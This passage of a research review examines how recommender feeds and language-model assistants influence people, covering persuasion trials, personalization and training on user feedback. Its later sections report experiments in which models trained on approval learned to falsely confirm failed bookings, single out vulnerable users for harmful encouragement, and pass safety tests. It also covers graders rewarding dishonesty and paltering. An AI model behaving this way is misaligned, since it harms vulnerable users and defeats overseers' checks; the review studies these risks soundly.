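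Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. If feeds reward outrage, politicians and journalists may write angrier posts, which people in the control group will also see. Suppose these posts make everybody 5 points colder towards the other party, and the ranked feed makes its own users another 1 point colder. An experiment that compares the two groups will measure an effect of 1 point, when the full effect on users of the ranked feed is 6. Kalra changed the feeds of only 1% of the platform's users, which left the incentives of the people who make its videos and posts unchanged. As a result, the estimate for individuals is cleaner, but the experiment can't detect collective effects.

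In some experiments, people stop using a platform altogether, which removes more of its influence, including that of the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. A similar study in 2020 found a drop in reported support for Trump, but the drop did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. People who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends there and stop seeing its news and advertising, so these results are only weak evidence about the effect of the recommender itself.

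### Did any system seek the change?

Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues themselves chose how to change the feeds, so even a large effect on attitudes would not show that a recommender had learned to produce it. Their results show that people respond to ranking, which is a condition for user tampering, but not that any platform's software exploits this response.

On X, popularity is a simpler explanation than tampering. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. An algorithm that promotes popular posts will favor whichever side produces more of them, even if it gains nothing from changing anyone's views. The company could also have built in a preference for one side, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on what a platform's owner wants. The simulated recommender that tampered with political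 readers adapted its choices to how each user would respond, but on X the share of conservative posts rose for both political groups, including Democrats, whose views barely changed.

These experiments compared what people saw and thought under different feeds. They did not test whether a recommender had learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. Researchers could test this by training two versions of a recommender, one of which gains no reward from its influence on users, and comparing what each shows to similar people.

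### The dispute over filter bubbles

Many critics of personalized feeds argue that they create filter bubbles, which make people more extreme by showing them mostly material that confirms their views. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that public claims about social media go far beyond the evidence. They argue that the average person sees little false or inflammatory content, that algorithms are not the main reason people come across it, and that polarization has major causes besides social media.

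In 2025, Naijia Liu and co-authors published four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos. The researchers made the recommendations either politically balanced or heavily slanted, and even strong slants had little effect on people's opinions about policy. However, the exposure was short, and the researchers chose the slant themselves, so the experiments tested one-sided recommendations rather than recommendations based on a detailed user model.

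Other researchers think the experiments miss the most important effects. Gauthier and colleagues argue that by the time an experiment switches an algorithm off, the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than their experiment could measure, since it would also affect what people write. Brady argues that even when engagement ranking doesn't change people's behavior, it changes the environment in which they form their views of political opponents. Critics also worry about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation, and companies can alter their algorithms during an experiment without telling the researchers.

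The two camps overlap. Ceren Budak and Andrew Guess, whose work supports the case for weak effects, also co-wrote *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They can hold without contradiction that feeds are not a main cause of polarization and that a better ranking would reduce it slightly.

The evidence is against the strong version of the filter-bubble argument. On Facebook and on the Indian platform, large changes in what people saw produced no measurable change in their views. The X experiment, however, contradicts the claim that feed algorithms have no political effect. Slow or collective effects remain possible, and experiments would not detect them, but that is not evidence that they exist. The case for detailed user models as a cause is weaker still, because the only experiment that isolated them found no effect on attitudes.

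A stronger test would assign people to a personalized or an impersonal feed on the day they join a platform, before the feed has influenced whom they follow, and survey them for several years. Detecting collective effects would require a platform to change the feed for whole regions at once. Most researchers can't do either without a company's help.

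## How persuasive are language models, and how much does knowing the person add?

Researchers who study chatbots can run experiments without a platform's help. They recruit people online, randomly assign them to different versions of a language model, and control what information each version gets about them. This lets the researchers measure how persuasive a model is without information about the person, and how much a profile adds.

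### Language models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

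The AI moved people by about 13 points compared with the control conversation. Randomly chosen members of the public managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2. The researchers also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, but averaged only 8.3 points. When 43 of them returned after coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, they averaged 9.7.

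In the fourth experiment, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limits changed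 more than the number of claims, since people also felt less understood by the slower, briefer AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply look like a strong case. More claims may also make it more likely that someone hears the argument they are most receptive to, and in that case a faster speaker would gain less from a user model. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments for taking the job in the other city, and only one would persuade Ruth. If the arguments are picked at random, a slow speaker who makes 12 has a 30% chance of using the right one, and a fast speaker who makes 37 has a 92.5% chance. A perfect model of Ruth would raise both chances to 100%, which adds 70 percentage points for the slow speaker but only 7.5 for the fast one.

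People may also be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to its position, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. This would help any chatbot, with or without a profile of the user. It may not apply to factual disputes, since *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no evidence that presenting the AI as a human expert made it less effective at reducing unfounded beliefs.

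### What happens when a model has to be accurate

In the contest with human experts, people mostly couldn't tell the persuaders' accurate claims from their inaccurate ones. A model might therefore be just as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classified about 90% of the theories as false.

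The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. In conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, the share of clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of those conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it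 had been before the instruction.

The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected to mislead, a practice called paltering. Even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by about 5 points. The job agency's one-sided pitch to Ruth works the same way. An instruction to state only accurate information would not rule out that pitch unless it also covered the overall impression.

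Some models now have comparable limits built in. In another experiment, four newer models were allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Such limits protect users only if the model's developer adds them and the operator can't remove them. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims from the first, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

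Making more false claims did not necessarily make the models more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief the least of the three compliant models, although 89% of its claims were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it the most with 41% false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this more directly by telling one model to use fabricated information in arguments about British politics. The model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Their most persuasive models did tend to be less accurate, probably because making many claims quickly leads to many errors. An accuracy rule may therefore do little to weaken persuasion on ordinary political questions, where both sides can make plenty of true claims. The rule weakened the case for conspiracy theories because most of them are false.

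### What the 81% figure compares

Neither the contest with human experts nor the conspiracy experiments tested whether a profile helps. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% compared with a human who had no information about the participant. This widely quoted figure therefore combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of adding the profile.

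The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an 81% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. Suppose 40% of the people who debate a human without a profile of them end up above a certain level of agreement. The odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. GPT-4 with a profile raised the odds by 81.2%, which would take them to 1.21, a probability of 55%. GPT-4 without a profile raised the odds by 21.9%, which would take the probability to 45%. On these estimates, replacing the human with GPT-4 accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points, and adding the profile accounts for the other 10.

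The estimate of the profile's effect is very uncertain. Giving GPT-4 a profile raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. If the probability without a profile is 45%, that interval puts the probability with one between 44% and 65%. The original article reported the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and they now say the comparison cannot establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage.

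Two later papers blur this distinction. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the experiment as confirming that personalization is "a decisive factor", although it mentions that the comparison was with humans. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites the 81.2% as evidence that conversational influence can be individualized, without giving the baseline for that figure. The experiment does support the claim that GPT-4 with a profile is more persuasive than ordinary people. The profile did not appear to help human debaters, whose odds of persuading were 15.7% lower with it, though chance could explain the difference.

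### Trials that isolate the profile

A better test of personalization compares the same model with and without information about the person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues. (Microtargeting means fitting messages to individuals or small groups.) Some participants received a message tailored to between one and nine of their own demographic and political characteristics, and others received one tailored to characteristics they did not have. A third group received the best message GPT-4 could write without that information.

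The untargeted message moved people by 6.2 points on average, the accurately targeted one by 4.8 and the wrongly targeted one by 3.1. The difference between accurate targeting and no targeting could be due to chance. Targeting made the message significantly weaker on two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO. Using more characteristics didn't help. Each additional one changed the effect by only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

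The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give the most precise estimate of how much personal information adds. They involved 76,977 people in Britain and tested three ways of using this information. The first and simplest added the person's initial rating of the issue, and their reasons for it, to the model's prompt. The second trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine more facts about the person, such as age, ideology and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model chose from 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, with or without the personal information, picking the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

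This last method resembles an operator choosing among drafts of a message to Ruth. If the best draft often depended on the person, the profile should have produced a clear gain. But none of the three methods added more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation in these experiments. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, and a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one.

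Tailoring to people's values has not shown an advantage either. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. An AI fact-checked the specific claim each person made, and for some participants it also tailored its arguments to their values. Both kinds of conversation reduced belief in the claim, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to values were also among the weaker strategies in the 2025 experiments. Models told to connect the issue to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

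Visibly tailoring explanations to a person can make them less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a fictional decision about a flood barrier and had an assistant argue against the experts' advice. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but it told some people that it would explain them through their job, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from that field. An assistant with a neutral tone and no tailoring was more persuasive than one that was only tailored or only warm. Combining warmth with tailoring brought persuasion back up, but not above the level of the neutral, untailored assistant.

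Other trials have found benefits from personalization. In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short charity appeals and let them donate from a 10-cent bonus. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to a different sort of person. Personalization helped in one experiment, and in the other, the mismatched appeals did worse.

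Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report clearer benefits from tailoring messages to psychological traits. In their first experiment, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and 120 people indicated which of each pair they found more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the extravert advertisement, and the same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people found similar but weaker effects, and telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities didn't remove the effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, likewise found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage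 of political advertisements tailored to personality.

The table sets out what each trial compared. The entry for Matz and colleagues describes their two iPhone experiments.

| Trial | Information about the person | Comparison | Added effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | Advertisement for the opposite trait | People preferred the matching advertisement for three of four traits |
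| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of greater agreement up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | GPT-4's best untargeted message | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, plus nine further facts in two methods | Same models without the information | 0.43 points higher |
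| Hopkins and colleagues | Values, as well as the person's claim | Tailoring to the claim alone | No significant difference |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or studies, and hobbies | Same arguments without personal references | Lower in a neutral tone |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Generic appeal | Gain in one of two experiments |

### Why the trials disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what targeted messages are compared with. In the microtargeting experiment, accurately targeted messages did 1.7 points better than messages written for the wrong person, but 1.4 points worse than a good general message, which is what a campaign without user models would use. Neither difference was significant, but the change of sign shows how much the result depends on the comparison. The iPhone experiments compared matching advertisements with opposite ones, so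 they can't show that a matching advertisement beats a good advertisement written for everyone.

The trials also measure different things. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people rate political advertisements as more persuasive when they suit their personality, but a person can rate a message highly without changing their mind. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, people noticed the tailoring slightly. They were 4.3 percentage points more likely to say that a targeted message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves, but the targeted messages changed their opinions no more than the untargeted ones did.

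Results can also change once a trial includes a proper control group. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots personalized their answers. In the first three, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy when the researchers analyzed the data afterward. The fourth added a group that received no personalized answers, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

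Another possible reason is that the profiles contained too little information. Many people of the same age, sex and party have little else in common, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that a model working from such facts may misjudge what a group believes or fall back on stereotypes. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued in a response that demographic facts should not help if people don't consider them important to who they are, and recommended using psychological traits instead. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result doesn't rule out effective personalization by AI. But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 experiments gave models each person's own account of their opinion and still found little benefit. An assistant with eight months of Ruth's conversations would have far more information, including which of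 its past suggestions she followed, and these trials didn't test profiles of that kind.

Message length may matter more than researchers have recognized. Several of the results that favor personalization come from settings where the persuader could say very little. The charity appeals had a limit of 280 characters, the iPhone texts were advertisements, and GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the ten-minute debates. Personalization did little or nothing in the longer political messages and the full conversations. This fits the example of the 40 arguments, in which a user model helps most when the speaker has room for only a few. The pattern is only suggestive, because the trials also differ in their topics, models and measures. Researchers could test it by giving one model the same profiles and varying how much it can write.

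Finally, these trials assigned each person a topic and a conversation, so they did not test whether a user model could help in choosing whom to approach and when. Costello and colleagues used machine learning to look for the people AI could persuade most. The estimated difference in belief between people whose AI argued for a conspiracy theory and people whose AI argued against it was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political identity, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed, so many of the facts in typical profiles would not have helped to find the most persuadable people. A record of how someone talks to their assistant might help more, since it could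 reveal how much they trust it.

### Adapting to what someone has just said

Even the models without a profile had some information about the people they talked to. If Ruth tells an assistant with no memory that she couldn't leave her father, it can reply that the other city is only an hour away by train. What the assistant infers about her is also a user model, although it lasts only as long as the conversation. The estimate of 0.43 points therefore measures what stored or supplied information adds to a model that can already respond to the person, rather than to one that can't adapt to people at all.

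The value of responding to the person is harder to measure. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with two versions of GPT were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A conversation lets the model answer objections, but it also lasts longer and can contain more information. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor microtargeted messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The study of election claims doesn't isolate the effect of responding to the person, because the AI addressed each person's own claim in both kinds of conversation and no control group received a general fact-check of similar length. The control groups received an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

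A cleaner experiment would give some people replies that a model wrote for them, and give others replies it wrote for someone else with the same opinion. Both groups would read the same amount of text, so any difference in persuasion would come from how well the replies fit the person. If the replies written for someone else were nearly as persuasive, that would suggest that models persuade mainly by supplying information. If they were much less persuasive, removing stored profiles would still leave an important part of the user model's influence.

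An assistant may also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size after each turn and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

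While the sensing was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. On a scale from 0 to 100, this difference would be about 10 points, more than 20 times the average gain from profiles in the 2025 experiments. But with so few participants, the confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 18. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it had the signals and 26% when it didn't. The chatbot also had to argue in at most two sentences at a time, which may have made adaptation more helpful than it would otherwise have been.

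The adaptive chatbot had both the signals and the instructions, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference. In preliminary tests, judges almost always recognized replies as adapted to the speaker's emotions when the model had both, but only 15% of the time when it had the instructions alone. The signals therefore changed what the model wrote, though Wei and colleagues did not check whether it had identified anyone's emotions correctly. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions, and a more assertive style might have persuaded people regardless of their signals. A stricter comparison would give the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate and pupil measurements.

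## Can training on user feedback teach a model to exploit vulnerable people?

In most of the persuasion trials, researchers told a model to change people's minds. A model trained on users' approval may learn to influence people without being told to, if that earns better ratings. Companies have good reasons to train this way, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free to collect and show whether customers are satisfied. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when some of its users reward harmful answers.

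They call a user gameable if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. One person may reward flattery, and another may reward the model for falsely claiming to have finished a task. Exploiting such users differs from user tampering because the model takes advantage of how they already respond and doesn't need to change what they want.

### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations gave them ten of each. They then trained the model to give more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those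 in the second, and used the updated model in the next round.

They repeated this in four settings. In the first, users asked for help with a booking, such as a flight or a restaurant table. The booking software always returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk people out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

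In the second setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or neglecting their medication. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the risk much more often. In the third setting, users asked about politics, and the model came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

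The fourth setting was a therapy chatbot. Users described a temptation, such as drinking, theft or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model's answers had been almost entirely harmless in most settings. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

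### When only 2% of users are gameable

In those runs, every user was gameable. This is plausible for the booking assistant, since no user can see the error, but less so for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with users who rewarded good advice. They gave the chatbot notes about each person, written as if from earlier conversations. The notes on gameable users implied that these people were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the notes on the others described independent people.

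Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

In a run with 10% gameable users, changing only the notes about one user changed the chatbot's advice. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through the week. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

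An example with invented ratings shows why training would produce this split. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating is 7.92 when everyone gets honest advice, 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement, and 8.02 when gameable users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice. Targeting gameable users therefore scores highest, but only by a tenth of a point, a difference that a company tracking average satisfaction might not notice.

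A model that couldn't tell these users apart would gain from encouragement only if more than about 55% of them were gameable. In the persuasion trials, personal information added little to a message's average effect. Here, the user model determines whether harming anyone is rewarded at all, and the people it puts at risk are too small a minority to affect an average much.

Williams and colleagues were concerned that describing users as gullible had made them too easy to identify, so they tried other cues. In these runs, half of the users were gameable:

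- In one run, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and it did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a model more careful with them.
- In another, there were no notes, and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had only one message to go on, but not when the conversation had two turns.
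- In a third, the opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish users only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

A model can therefore learn to use an arbitrary cue, or build a user model during the conversation. These runs don't show that it could do either if only 2% of users were gameable. At that share, with the invented ratings, a cue would have to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among others for encouraging the users who show it to raise the average rating. Notes that describe someone as extremely trusting might be that informative, but a turn of phrase in one message probably would not be.

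### Remedies that hid the problem

Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could lead a developer to believe that a harmful model was safe.

Williams and colleagues also had a second language model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed the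 worst conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

Having the model reason in writing before it answered almost never helped. Its reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about anything like intent.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery, and one of toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. Scores often barely moved, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The test questions came without notes about a vulnerable person,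 so nothing in them triggered the behavior. A developer could look for the behavior in the model's answers to the training conversations, but outside testers usually can't see those conversations.

### Annotators and automated graders

Companies have traditionally trained assistants on the judgments of paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't exploit an individual annotator's weaknesses. The main exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because what they write gives the model information about them.

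General tricks can still do harm. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators on factual and coding questions.

Developers also use automated graders, and a model can learn to act on its beliefs about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy tasks it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

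A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The grader was software, so the experiment didn't involve exploiting a person, but it shows that training can make a large commercial model respond more strongly to information about what its grader rewards. If users' ratings supplied the reward, the same tendency could make a model more sensitive to what each user would approve of.

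### From simulated users to ChatGPT

The feedback experiments used simulated users and models much smaller than today's leading assistants. Some of the settings were also unrealistic, with booking software that always failed or risky choices that reliably turned out well. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Repeating the experiment with real users would have been expensive and, in settings like therapy, ethically difficult.

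The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Their main results came from conversations of only one or two turns, so myopic training, which optimizes only for immediate reward, gives little protection when users approve of the harmful answer immediately.

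The best-known case outside simulation is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

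The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

As in the simulations, the usual checks failed to catch the problem. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it, so users' approval influenced the release decision as well as the training.

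The episode shows that real feedback can push a widely used assistant towards pleasing people at their expense. It doesn't show that the model targeted anyone, since OpenAI described a general change in behavior and did not report whether vulnerable users received different answers. Because the update combined several changes, the company could give only an early assessment of how much the new reward contributed.

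Cursor monitored how often its coding model edited code, which is easy to count, and so caught the model avoiding risky edits. Bad advice that the user appreciates is much harder to detect.

### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

OpenAI also reported that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies tested this more directly. Jain and Park asked models about personal conflicts in which members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault on the person's part 30% of the time, and adding a memory profile raised that rate by 45 points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

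For the three models that changed, the full conversations had much smaller effects than the profiles, between 2 and 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain part of the difference. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, became 15 points more agreeable after reading machine-written conversations that contained nothing about the user.

Jain and Park also had people rate how closely a model's explanations of political issues matched their own views. The match improved only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Matching someone's politics therefore seems to require an accurate user model, although general agreeableness can increase without one.

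*Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise compared stored memories with the original chat history. Answers based on memories were sycophantic 2.38 times as often on science questions and 1.55 times as often on moral ones. But the rate on science questions was still only 3.9% with the standard memory system, compared with 31.2% on moral questions. In *PersistBench* (2026), removing memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but about 30% of answers were still judged sycophantic. The software that judged the answers had access to the memories even when the model didn't, so it may have counted some answers as sycophantic that agreed with the memories only by chance.

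The length of a conversation seems to affect sycophancy less than its content does. In 80,433 trials by Prasad, described in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), longer conversations reliably increased sycophancy only in smaller models. Whether the earlier conversation contained mostly agreement or mostly correction had a much larger effect. Deleting Ruth's profile would probably make her assistant somewhat less inclined to agree with her, but wouldn't remove the tendency.

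### What real users reward

Sycophancy also affects people who do not seem especially vulnerable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disagreed with them.

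Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects held across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible.

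The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. They also measured intentions after a single conversation, not lasting changes. Still, the results weaken the idea that only a small minority gives feedback that a model can game. If most people prefer a model that takes their side, training on their ratings can make it sycophantic towards everyone, even if it has no model of the user.

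There is similar evidence from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk of distortion was generally higher for more vulnerable users.

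In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the model's suggestions in ways that conflicted with their values, and those users often expressed regret. Users can give a low rating for harm they notice, but they have no reason to do so for a false belief they still hold.

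These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations. They can't show whether people would have preferred a less risky answer to the same question. The study also didn't test whether Claude had learned to treat vulnerable people differently.

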